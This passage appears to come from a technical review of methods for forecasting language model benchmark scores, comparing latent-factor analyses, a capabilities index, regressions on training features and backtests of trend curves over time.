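Kearns (2025) examines these factors in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Principal component analysis does not account for errors in benchmark scores, which arise from wrong answer keys and from test questions that leaked into training data. Kearns argues that the factors therefore overfit the benchmarks used to build them, and that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. The thesis proposes a model with size as an explicit input, in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with allowance for measurement error. When fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, this model predicted benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

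Here, an added input and a noise term improved predictions for unseen benchmarks, not for later models, so the result doesn't settle which method would forecast the next generation better. The earlier table also only partly supports the claim about size. If PC-1 measured only scale, it should forecast about as well as compute, but it did better on five of seven targets. It looks more like scale adjusted for how efficiently each developer used it. Leaked test questions remain a problem for both methods' inputs. If a model has memorised answers to the ordinary benchmarks, its factors will be too high, and so will the forecast for the target task. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this.

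All of their models predate reasoning models, the first of which appeared in September 2024, the month the advance test closed (on September 1). Factors should account for that change better than compute or pretraining loss in one respect, because benchmark scores measured after all training include whatever reinforcement learning added. But the curve would still be accurate only if the old relation between the ordinary benchmarks and the target held. Reasoning training might raise scores on mathematics and agent tasks much more than scores on common sense, and β, estimated on models without that training, would then be wrong.

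The eight benchmarks are also too easy for current models. GPT-4 already scored 95% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage, and 96% on the ARC Challenge. Two models much stronger than GPT-4 would get nearly the same score on both, and nearly the same forecast. Applying the method to current models would require estimating new factors from harder benchmarks.

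## How many latent factors the benchmark record supports

The method of Ruan and colleagues needs scores for nearly every model on the same few tests. No such set of scores covers both the models of 2023 and those of today, because researchers replace tests that models have mastered with harder ones. To put all these models on one scale, a forecaster has to link tests that mostly different models took. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by assuming a single latent factor. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which every benchmark measures a separate ability, uncorrelated with the others.

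### One capability per model

Ho and colleagues predict each score with a logistic function of slope × (capability − difficulty), so a model's predicted score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimise the squared errors.

Epoch AI's published scores on mathematics tests illustrate how the joining works. Llama 2 7B solved 17% of GSM8K and has no score on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a US competition. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, solved 87% of OTIS Mock AIME and has no score on GSM8K. GPT-4 took both tests, scoring 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so OTIS Mock AIME must be much harder. The index puts Llama 2 7B at 98, GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5 at 150.

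This link is weaker than it looks. Only five models in that dataset took both tests, and all five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the other. Near the ends of an S-curve, a large difference in capability barely changes the score, so these results provide little evidence of how far apart the two tests are. The full index also uses other benchmarks to connect them.

Shared benchmarks make it possible to estimate 253 parameters from 1,324 scores. Each new model adds only one parameter, its capability, and Ho and colleagues excluded models with three or fewer scores, so at least four scores inform each capability estimate. A second capability per model would raise the count to 466 parameters and reduce the scores per parameter from 5.2 to 2.8. A third would raise the count to 677, leaving about 2 scores per parameter.

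Regularisation handles cases where the scores alone can't determine a value. If a model scored zero on every test it took, an unpenalised fit would push its estimated capability towards minus infinity. A penalty on large values keeps the estimate finite but can't supply the missing information. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet.

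### How well one number predicts

The average R² between predicted and actual scores is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures are in-sample, since the scores being predicted were also used to estimate the capabilities and fit the curves.

The index's R² of 0.85 on METR's time horizons comes from a better test, because the original index did not include them. The fitted equation is

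time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is the model's capability, so an increase of 0.19 doubles the predicted horizon, and an error of 0.1 changes it by about 45%.

FrontierMath's higher R² of 0.97 is based on about ten models, which leaves only about four for testing the fitted line. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few to test. Among the other 18, the median R² was 0.62. Six had a higher R² than the index, but each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the index. R² varies more in small samples, so the highest of the 18 values will tend to come from a benchmark with few models.

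SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so it predicted worse than the mean would have. This is surprising because METR's tasks are also mostly software work. The result suggests that averaging over many tests can matter more than choosing the one that looks most relevant, although the samples are small here too.

Epoch AI now fits the index to 264 models' scores on 59 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons, so nobody can repeat this test cleanly with the current version.

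### What one number leaves out

Two models can have the same index value but very different scores on the same benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, o3-mini at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking both have an index of 138.6, but o3-mini solved 64% of OTIS Mock AIME and Opus 4.1 solved 40%.

Ho and colleagues found similar prediction errors that depend on which company made the model. On SWE-bench Verified, the index predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

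In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for a pattern in these leftovers. The first component had positive weights on the benchmarks and accounted for about half the variance. The second had positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on video understanding, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Burnham named the second component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

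The second component was only borderline significant by a standard check. Burnham also had to fill in missing scores from each model's five nearest neighbours, which may make the data look more orderly than they are. Even a real second factor would be hard to use in a forecast. Forecasters can extend the trend in general capability, but to predict Claudiness they would need to know which company will build the next leading model and what it will train that model to do.

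### Counting factors by explained variance

Kearns describes two of the earliest factor analyses of language models, which borrowed their methods from research on human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to group tests by the abilities that psychologists distinguish in humans, but that model did not fit the data. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

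Two newer analyses are Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Kearns also ran a factor analysis on the parts of BIG-Bench Hard.

| Analysis | AI models | Tests | Factors kept | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Tasks from the HELM collection | 3 | 33%* |
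| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72%* |

*Share of the variance that the tests have in common, not of all variance.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the number of factors. Most use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor if it is larger than random data of the same size would produce. With thousands of models, even a very small factor passes, so a factor can be real but too small to improve a forecast. The 4,395 models are also far from independent, since the leaderboard they come from covers only 64 architectures.

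Comparing models released years apart also raises every correlation because, as Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* points out, such models will rank the same way on almost any test. Krakauer split the data by period and found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The last period has only four models, so the drop is too uncertain to show that one factor is no longer enough, though it would fit a new split between reasoning and recall. Four models can't produce more than three components, so the largest would have at least a third of the variance even if the scores were noise.

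Even the shape of the curve can change the count. Suppose there is only one ability, and two tests with a slope of 1 have difficulties of −3 and 3. As capability rises from −3 to 0 and then to 3, scores go like this:

| Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50% |

The first step mostly raises the easy score and the second mostly raises the hard one. A method that assumes linear relationships needs two factors to describe this, although the models differ in only one ability.

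This may have happened in Kearns's data. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in a straight-line model, while the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% in a logistic model. Kearns argues that explicitly including model size shows that the dominant factor is illusory. But the logistic model gave nearly the same split whether or not it included size, so the switch from a straight line to a logistic curve seems to explain most of the difference.

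Model size also explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So even among models of the same size, those that did well on one test tended to do well on many others.

### Testing factors on held-out scores

In the thesis, Kearns compared three ways of predicting scores on a test left out of the factor analysis. For each of the 19 tests, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores to fit the relation between those capabilities and the left-out test, and then predicted the top 20%. The errors below are on a logistic scale, not in percentage points.

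| Method | Mean squared error on held-out scores |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Kearns's structured model, with size and measurement error | 1.16 |

Both latent-factor methods clearly beat size alone. The difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and 70% of it comes from one test about the order of events. Without that test, the errors are 0.99 and 0.89. Both methods used five dimensions, so the comparison doesn't show how many are best.

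Kearns compared the structured model with a plain factor model only on the data used to fit them. The plain model matched the correlations among scores slightly better, but the structured model did better on two criteria that penalise extra parameters. Neither result tests forecasting, so we don't yet know whether adding size to a plain factor model would improve its predictions on new data.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) chose the number of factors by held-out error in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table. They hid some of the known scores and predicted them with a method that fills the gaps, keeps only the strongest r components, and repeats until the values settle. Error was lowest at r = 2 and rose with each higher r they report, both for raw scores and for scores on a logistic scale.

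They also estimated the shared structure without a group of newer models, then predicted those models' missing scores from their available ones. Two factors were still best on the logistic scale. This is the strongest evidence here for a small number of factors, because the table includes recent models and most of those with a recorded type are reasoning models.

A third factor is hard to estimate from such a sparse table. It adds one more number to estimate for each of the 84 models and each of the 133 benchmarks, and some benchmarks have scores from only eight models. These data can therefore support two factors, though a fuller table might support more. Ruan and colleagues got their best results with three factors, using an almost complete table.

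Two components also explained more than 90% of the variance in every complete block taken from the table. This is weaker evidence for a small number of factors than it seems, because one block has only four benchmarks and another has only six models, so neither could have had many components.

Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with their general factor. The second factor has long-document and coding benchmarks at one end, and web search and competition mathematics at the other. Four of the five models at the coding end are Claude models, much as in Burnham's analysis. However, agent benchmarks were at the Claude end of Burnham's factor, while here the ones that involve web search are at the opposite end. Two of the five benchmarks at that opposite end are mathematics competitions from 2026, so the factor may partly separate old tests from new ones.

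To predict scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a tool called BenchPress. It starts from each model's average and each benchmark's average, then adds a two-factor correction, so it in effect uses three numbers per model. Its predictions of hidden scores missed by a median of 4.6 points. The researchers chose the median because a few errors were very large, so this figure doesn't show how bad the worst misses were.

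Adding more factors could hardly have reduced the typical error much further, because much of the error left after two factors is probably measurement noise. Rerunning the same test can move a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can move it by more than 5.

Separate regressions for each benchmark did about as well as BenchPress where there were enough data, with a median error of 4.64 points on 84% of the hidden scores. Each prediction averaged several regressions with one input each. A single regression with several inputs would have overfit, because pairs of benchmarks often had only 5 to 12 models in common.

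They also simulated real use by predicting the scores of 27 models from data that predated each model's release. Given five scores from the new model, the median error was 4.83 points. This is a conditional forecast, like those of Ruan and colleagues, because the five scores must come from a finished model.

### Which tests get built

A general factor could reflect the choice of benchmarks as much as the nature of the models. Researchers build benchmarks that are difficult but not impossible for current models, and Epoch AI looks for ones that are widely used and not yet solved. A skill that no developer works on, or that improves independently of other skills, is less likely to have a popular benchmark.

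The correlations extend beyond similar tests. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. The median estimate of capability growth was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. The index therefore doesn't depend on a few tests, but leaving tests out can't show how the index would change if it included very different ones.

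To check for one kind of distortion, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publish, and so have a reason to train for, with benchmarks that companies ignore. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the published benchmarks, equal to about a fifth of a year of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large.

Burnham describes two explanations for the general factor, which benchmark scores can't easily tell apart. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced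 mathematics.

A one-factor forecast faces different risks in these two worlds. If abilities are unrelated, scores will keep rising together only while developers keep paying for progress on every ability. A company that cut its spending on mathematics would break the pattern, and forecasters couldn't predict this from past correlations. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

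### Arbitrary units

The numbers on the index have no natural meaning. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 for convenience, which is as harmless as choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It is a stronger claim that the scale is linear, so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

That claim depends on the assumed curve. On a test with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes the steps from 50% to 88% and from 88% to 98% worth 2 units each. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the first step almost four times as large as the second. The two versions fitted about equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). Overlap between tests limits how far the scales can differ, but it doesn't prove that equal steps on the index are equal gains in ability.

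The units of capability don't affect estimates of missing scores, because the same curve converts capability back into a score. But they do affect forecasts that extend a trend. Growth that is a straight line on one scale can bend on another, and extrapolating on each scale will then predict different scores for future models. A forecast from a one-factor index therefore still depends on the choice of curve, which isn't included in the count of factors or inputs.

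## Regressions that add facts about how a model was trained

Developers choose a model's size, training text and architecture before training starts, so a regression on those choices could in principle predict scores earlier than a latent factor, which can describe a model only after someone has tested it. The regression could also capture causes of performance that compute doesn't measure. Differences in training text, for example, probably explain much of why Phi-2 beat BLOOM on MMLU with a seventeenth of the compute.

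### Design features of 92 open models

Liu and colleagues tested this idea on base models released between 2019 and 2024, with up to 110 billion parameters. Few developers publish their training text, so the researchers also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt. They then used another language model to sort the passages into web text, code, books and so on. For models with public training text, the share of web text in the passages closely tracked the real share (correlation 0.92), but the share of books did not (0.37).

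The researchers predicted scores with XGBoost, a program that adds up many small decision trees. Each tree sorts models into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 7 billion parameters, and gives every model in a group the same adjustment. The researchers started with size and token count, then kept adding whichever of several dozen features reduced the error most. The final regressions used between one and seven features besides size and token count. The researchers measured error by splitting the models into three sets and predicting the scores in each set from the other two.

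The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points. The first column of errors comes from a linear regression on the logarithms of model size and token count.

| Task | Straight line, size and tokens | Trees, size and tokens | Trees, added features | Reduction from added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
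| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 17% |
| ARC Challenge | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 16% |
| GSM8K | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU, no examples in the prompt | 9.1 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 14% |
| MMLU, five examples | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 9% |

On four more tasks, scored with the Brier score, the added features reduced error by 16% on one and by 3 to 5% on the other three.

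Changing the shape of the curve helped more than adding features in 7 of the 13 comparisons. On MMLU with five examples, replacing the straight line with trees more than halved the error, while adding six more features reduced it by less than half a point. On Lambada, however, the trees barely helped until they had the added features.

The most widely useful addition was the share of code in the training text, which the procedure selected in seven of the 13. Models with more code did better on HumanEval and worse on several language tasks. Liu and colleagues checked this by training small models. Raising the share of code from 10% to 25% cut the loss on HumanEval answers from 1.53 to 1.33, while the loss on Lambada rose slightly, from 3.41 to 3.43. This is some evidence that the share of code affects performance directly, although the models had only 460 million parameters and the researchers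 stopped training early.

The other selected features look less stable. For MMLU without examples, the procedure picked the type of layer normalisation, the activation function and the share of code, but with five examples it picked six features that included none of these. Liu and colleagues don't describe a separate set of models for choosing features, so the models used to test the final regressions probably also influenced which features were selected. Their very small p-values come from reshuffling the same 92 models 50 times, which shows that the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky split, but not that it would carry over to new models.

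### Holding out whole families

The splits also appear to be by individual model rather than by model family. The collection includes at least 17 Pythia models, 16 of which form pairs. The two models in each pair are the same size, but one was trained on the original text and the other on the same text with duplicates removed. When a random three-way split holds out one of these 16 models, the other model in its pair is in the fitting data about two-thirds of the time.

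This makes a regression with many inputs look more accurate than it is, because design features can identify a family. Suppose one family scores ten points higher than others of its size because its developer cleaned the text unusually well, but nobody recorded the cleaning. If it is also the only family with a certain type of normalisation, the trees will attribute the ten points to normalisation. They will then predict the family's held-out members accurately, but overpredict a new family that uses the same normalisation without the cleaner text. A regression on size and tokens can benefit from the same leak, since members of a family often share a token count, but it has fewer inputs that distinguish families.

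The results also do not show how well the method predicts the performance of models larger than those in the data. A tree has no size thresholds above the largest model in the data, so it makes the same adjustment for size to that model and to one ten times larger. Liu and colleagues say they prioritised interpolation over extrapolation.

### One efficiency term per family

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, replace the list of design features with a single question, which is how efficiently a family turns size and text into ability. They assume that a few latent skills determine all the benchmark scores. For family i and skill k,

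skill = αᵢₖ + βₖ₁ log N + βₖ₂ log D + βₖ₃ log N · log D

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. The β slopes are the same for every family. The α term is the family's efficiency at that skill, and it absorbs data quality, later training and anything else the family's models share. Each benchmark score is an S-curve function of a weighted sum of the skills.

The law can predict the score of a larger model in a new family from the score of one small model. Suppose the shared slopes imply a score of 27% for the small model and 62% for the large one, but the small model actually scores 50%. That is 1 unit better than expected on the logistic scale. Adding 1 unit to the large model's forecast raises it from 62% to 82%.

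Sharing skills across benchmarks keeps the number of fitted parameters low. With three skills and 12 benchmarks, Sloth has 69 parameters plus 3 for each model family. Fitting a separate compute curve to each benchmark, with an intercept for each family, takes 36 parameters plus 12 for each family. For 30 families, Sloth has 159 parameters in total, compared with 396 for the separate curves.

Maia Polo and colleagues kept only the smallest model of each test family in the fitting data and predicted the rest of the family. When they tested a base family, they also removed its instruction-tuned version from the fitting data, and vice versa. Sloth's average error was similar to or lower than that of a version that fitted every benchmark separately, and it often beat curves based on compute. This is a much better test of added inputs than a random split of models. However, the forecasts for BLOOM,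 from 2022, could draw on models from 2024, so it wasn't a backtest.

On some benchmarks, a single intercept for all families predicted about as well as family-specific terms. For AgentBench, where few models had scores, the researchers dropped the family terms to avoid overfitting.

Sloth usually needs scores from at least one model in the same family, which limits its use outside AI companies. A developer can train the small model first, but outsiders often get the small and large models on the same day. Without the small model's scores, outsiders must use an intercept shared across families, which doesn't capture differences between developers' training recipes.

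### Filling in a table of scores

*Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) uses a technique that online shops use to recommend products. It learns a set of numbers for each model and each task from the known scores, then combines them to predict the missing scores. The researchers collected scores for 72 models on 29 tasks, covering 56% of the possible model-task pairs. They also recorded four facts about each task and 12 about each model, such as its family, size and context window (how much text it can take in at once).

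They hid a random 5% of the known scores, about 58 at a time. Adding facts about how each model was trained to a neural network that already took the model and task as inputs lowered the average error from 8.9 to 7.9 points. But most of a model's other scores stayed in the fitting data, so this tests how well the network fills in missing scores for existing models.

When no scores from a larger model were available, an ordinary scaling law fitted to smaller models in the same family had lower squared error than Zhang and colleagues' method, even though the scaling law tended to predict scores near 50% on every task. With two scores from the larger model, their method did better than the scaling law. Adding those scores lowered the method's squared error for eight of the 12 models listed and raised it for the other four, including Gemma 7B, for which the average error grew from 18 to 26 points.

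The researchers also entered zero wherever a developer had not published a figure, so a model with undisclosed GPU hours was recorded as using none. The estimated effect of a design choice can then partly reflect whether developers disclosed it.

### Compute, date and developer

Forecasters who can't get detailed facts about a model usually know who made it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much the developer's identity adds to compute and date. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

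ln(score / (1 − score)) = β · log10 C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, corrected for guessing. The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to 69%.

They divided the R² among the inputs by averaging the gain from each input over every order in which the inputs could be added. Compute explained 32% of the variation, and developer and date together explained 21%, mostly through developer. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so the sample is less varied than 809 separately trained models would be.

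The period effect between the first and last thirds of the sample is equivalent to 7.5 times more compute. Nearly all of that gain came by the middle third, so anyone who extended the early efficiency trend would have overestimated the later models.

Developer effects vary widely. Microsoft's models performed as if they had about 60 times the compute of small developers' models, and DeepSeek's as if they had 2.3 times. But the estimates are least precise for the companies whose models people most want to forecast. OpenAI's effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69. At the estimated slope, the 95% interval for OpenAI's compute efficiency runs from one-fifth to more than 500 times that of small developers.

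Knowing a model's developer also leaves much of the variation in compute efficiency unexplained. Among major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for date and company. If a company's typical model scores 50%, a model at the 10th percentile would score roughly 35% with the same compute, and one at the 90th roughly 65%.

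Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, with GPT-4.5, which scored 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9 to that gain, general progress +0.7, the change of developer +0.3, and the remainder specific to each model −1.3.

This result depends heavily on two numbers, GPT-4.5's compute and the slope β. The compute figure, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outside estimate. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall by 0.8. When the researchers fitted only the larger models from major developers, β was 0.47, which would cut compute's contribution from 2.9 to 1.7. Still, compute remained the main driver of progress at the frontier when they repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from outside estimates.

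All these shares describe the models used to fit the equation. Mertens and colleagues did not use it to predict later models, and they left out reasoning models.

### Training on the test task

Date and developer may partly stand in for something else. Developers increasingly include exam-style questions and worked solutions in their training data, which can raise benchmark scores even if the model never sees a question from the benchmark itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this practice with 56 base models. They fitted

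accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · new

where r is the score from guessing, c is the compute at which scores start to rise, and "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap between old and new models became small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families, which had seemed to differ greatly in quality, now followed much the same trend with compute.

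Changing the format of the questions gave similar results. Newer models had no significant advantage on the ARC Challenge or HellaSwag when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models had a large advantage. On MMLU, that advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. Practice at multiple choice explains this pattern more easily than memorised test questions do.

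The evidence on mathematics is more ambiguous, because practice on 600,000 problems teaches both mathematics and the test format. Newer models may really have been better at mathematics before the extra training let the older ones catch up.

The adjustment also made compute a better predictor. Among the older models, a straight line from log compute to MMLU accuracy had an R² of 0.63 before fine-tuning and 0.95 after 64,000 examples. These are in-sample figures, but they suggest that preparing models equally can partly replace extra inputs. Differences in preparation may also explain some of what the other regressions found. Liu and colleagues found that models whose free writing contained more question words did better on the ARC Challenge and Winogrande, and they linked the question words to training on synthetic questions and answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem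 on MMLU-Pro, so some of what Mertens and colleagues count as general progress or a developer's "secret sauce" may be preparation for the test.

Forecasters can't simply switch to adjusted scores. Adjusting a score requires access to the model's weights and enough suitable training data. The adjusted score is also a different quantity from the published one, so to predict the published score, forecasters still have to guess how much the next developer will train for that benchmark.

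### Inputs that are themselves forecasts

Most of these facts are unpublished for frontier models and unknown for future ones. A forecaster who doesn't know the share of code in a 2028 model's training data can enter the historical average, but the forecast will then be close to one from size and tokens alone. A specific guess could do better, or it could add an error that the simpler regression would have avoided. Some facts aren't available until the model has been trained. In six of Liu and colleagues' 13 regressions, at least one selected feature came from text that the finished model had written.

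Errors in the basic inputs can easily outweigh the gains from adding more inputs. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated, a threefold error in compute changes a forecast from 50% to 59%. Liu and colleagues' added features reduced the error by only 0.3 to 2.7 points on the tasks in the table, even when every input was known.

The case for extra inputs is much stronger when a developer is planning a larger version of an existing model. The developer already knows the training recipe and the smaller model's scores, so it has to guess few of the inputs.

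## Backtests over time: which inputs and which curves predicted later models

An outsider forecasting next year's best AI model rarely knows its size, training text or architecture, but always knows the date the forecast is for. To test how well such limited information predicts later models, researchers have made forecasts using only earlier models and compared them with the later models' results.

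### Compute or date, directly or in two steps

Pimpale and colleagues ran this test on 38 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the hardest level of MATH. They used six methods to predict benchmark scores. Each method started from either training compute or release date and predicted the score directly, through Elo, or through PC-1.

The direct method fits a two-parameter S-curve to the frontier models. The two-step method uses four parameters, two for a straight line fitted to the frontier models and two for an S-curve fitted to all available models. The S-curve includes non-frontier models because the researchers expected the relationship between general ability and benchmark scores to be the same for both groups.

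They also replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that would reach the same loss under Hoffmann's formula. Developers often train small models on far more text than is optimal under Hoffmann's rule, since small models are cheaper to run. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but counts as about 3.6 × 10^23.

Each route forecast one quarter of the models at a time from all the earlier ones (an expanding window). These are the RMSEs on frontier models:

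| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting from date through PC-1 did best, with a third less error than forecasting from date alone. The extra step probably helped because it let the researchers estimate the S-curve from all the models instead of only the few on the frontier. Adding two fitted parameters to such a small dataset would normally be risky.

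Going from compute through Elo raised the error by two-thirds, so an extra step can also make forecasts worse. There was little sign of this in the fit, because compute and Elo have a strong linear relationship for frontier models (R² of at least 0.91 in the full data). One possible cause is that Chatbot Arena users reward improvements that developers make after pretraining, which the compute figure leaves out.

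Release date predicts performance well only for frontier models. In a separate test, the researchers fitted S-curves to all the models and predicted the later models' performance from their actual input values. Release date did worst, with an RMSE of 0.146, compared with 0.102 for compute, 0.080 for Elo and 0.068 for PC-1. Developers release weak models all the time, so release date is a poor guide to how an average model performs.

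The table's two columns are also less comparable than they appear, because Pimpale and colleagues defined the frontier separately for each input. A model is on the date frontier if no earlier model scored higher, and on the compute frontier if no model with less compute scored higher. A small, efficient model could be on the compute frontier without ever having the highest score to date, so the two columns probably cover partly different models.

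There were few frontier models to test, and some windows lasted only two months. If an RMSE comes from k independent forecast errors, its standard error is roughly 1/√(2k) of its value. With ten errors that is 22%, which is more than the gap between 0.082 and 0.095. Using six benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only partly, because a model that beats its forecast on one tends to beat it on the others. The evidence that PC-1 is a better intermediate step than Elo is therefore weak when the forecast starts from date, but the evidence against going from compute to Elo is stronger.

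For their own forecasts, the researchers chose date through Elo, the second-best route, because nearly all frontier models had Elo ratings and many lacked the scores that PC-1 requires. Some forecasts were very uncertain. The researchers had scores for only eight models on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and resampling their data gave a 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033 for when AI would match human experts on it.

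### Eight curves through the same dates

Almost all the models in that study predate reasoning models, so it couldn't show how a trend in date copes with a sudden change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by comparing eight curves, with t as the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | 2 |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | a + bt for each group | 4 |
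| Straight line with at most one bend | Bend chosen from the data | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | 4 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to four measures of capability: its own capabilities index (the ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The researchers started with enough models to give each curve at least four or five points, forecast all the later ones, then added one model and repeated. Before comparing the curves, they chose errors up to six months ahead as their main test of accuracy.

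Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the ECI, time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This held whether the researchers used only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from the largest companies.

On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the test might have missed a real change.

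The split succeeded with one added input, whether a model was a reasoning model. That input varied separately from the date because developers released both kinds of model for several months. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, came out in December 2024 and scores 142.7 on the ECI. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, came out two months later and scores 137.6. In a curve with only the date as input, that drop can only appear as noise.

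Epoch AI also benefited from hindsight. It fitted every line without the later scores, but it already knew what kind of change had occurred. The result is good evidence that separate lines were useful once some reasoning models existed, but much weaker evidence that a forecaster could have anticipated the change.

The split is also imperfect because "reasoning model" covers several changes that happened around the same time. Developers increased the computation that models use while answering and relied more on reinforcement learning. A future model could have some of these changes without the others.

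### Accelerating curves that look alike

Several of the accelerating curves also forecast well, and Epoch AI could not determine which was right. An example shows why. Suppose an index gains 10 points in 18 months and another 22 in the next 18. A quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola can all pass exactly through the start, middle and end of that record. In between they are never much more than a point apart. Their forecasts, in points above the starting value, look like this:

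| Curve | At the end of the data | Six months later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at the recent pace | 32 | 39 | 61 |
| Quadratic | 32 | 42 | 80 |
| Exponential | 32 | 44 | 107 |
| Hyperbola | 32 | 47 | 267 |

A six-month test can't reliably tell these curves apart, because measurement error and ordinary differences between models can hide a gap of a few points. After two years, the choice of curve matters far more than any error in the data, and six months after that the hyperbola reaches infinity.

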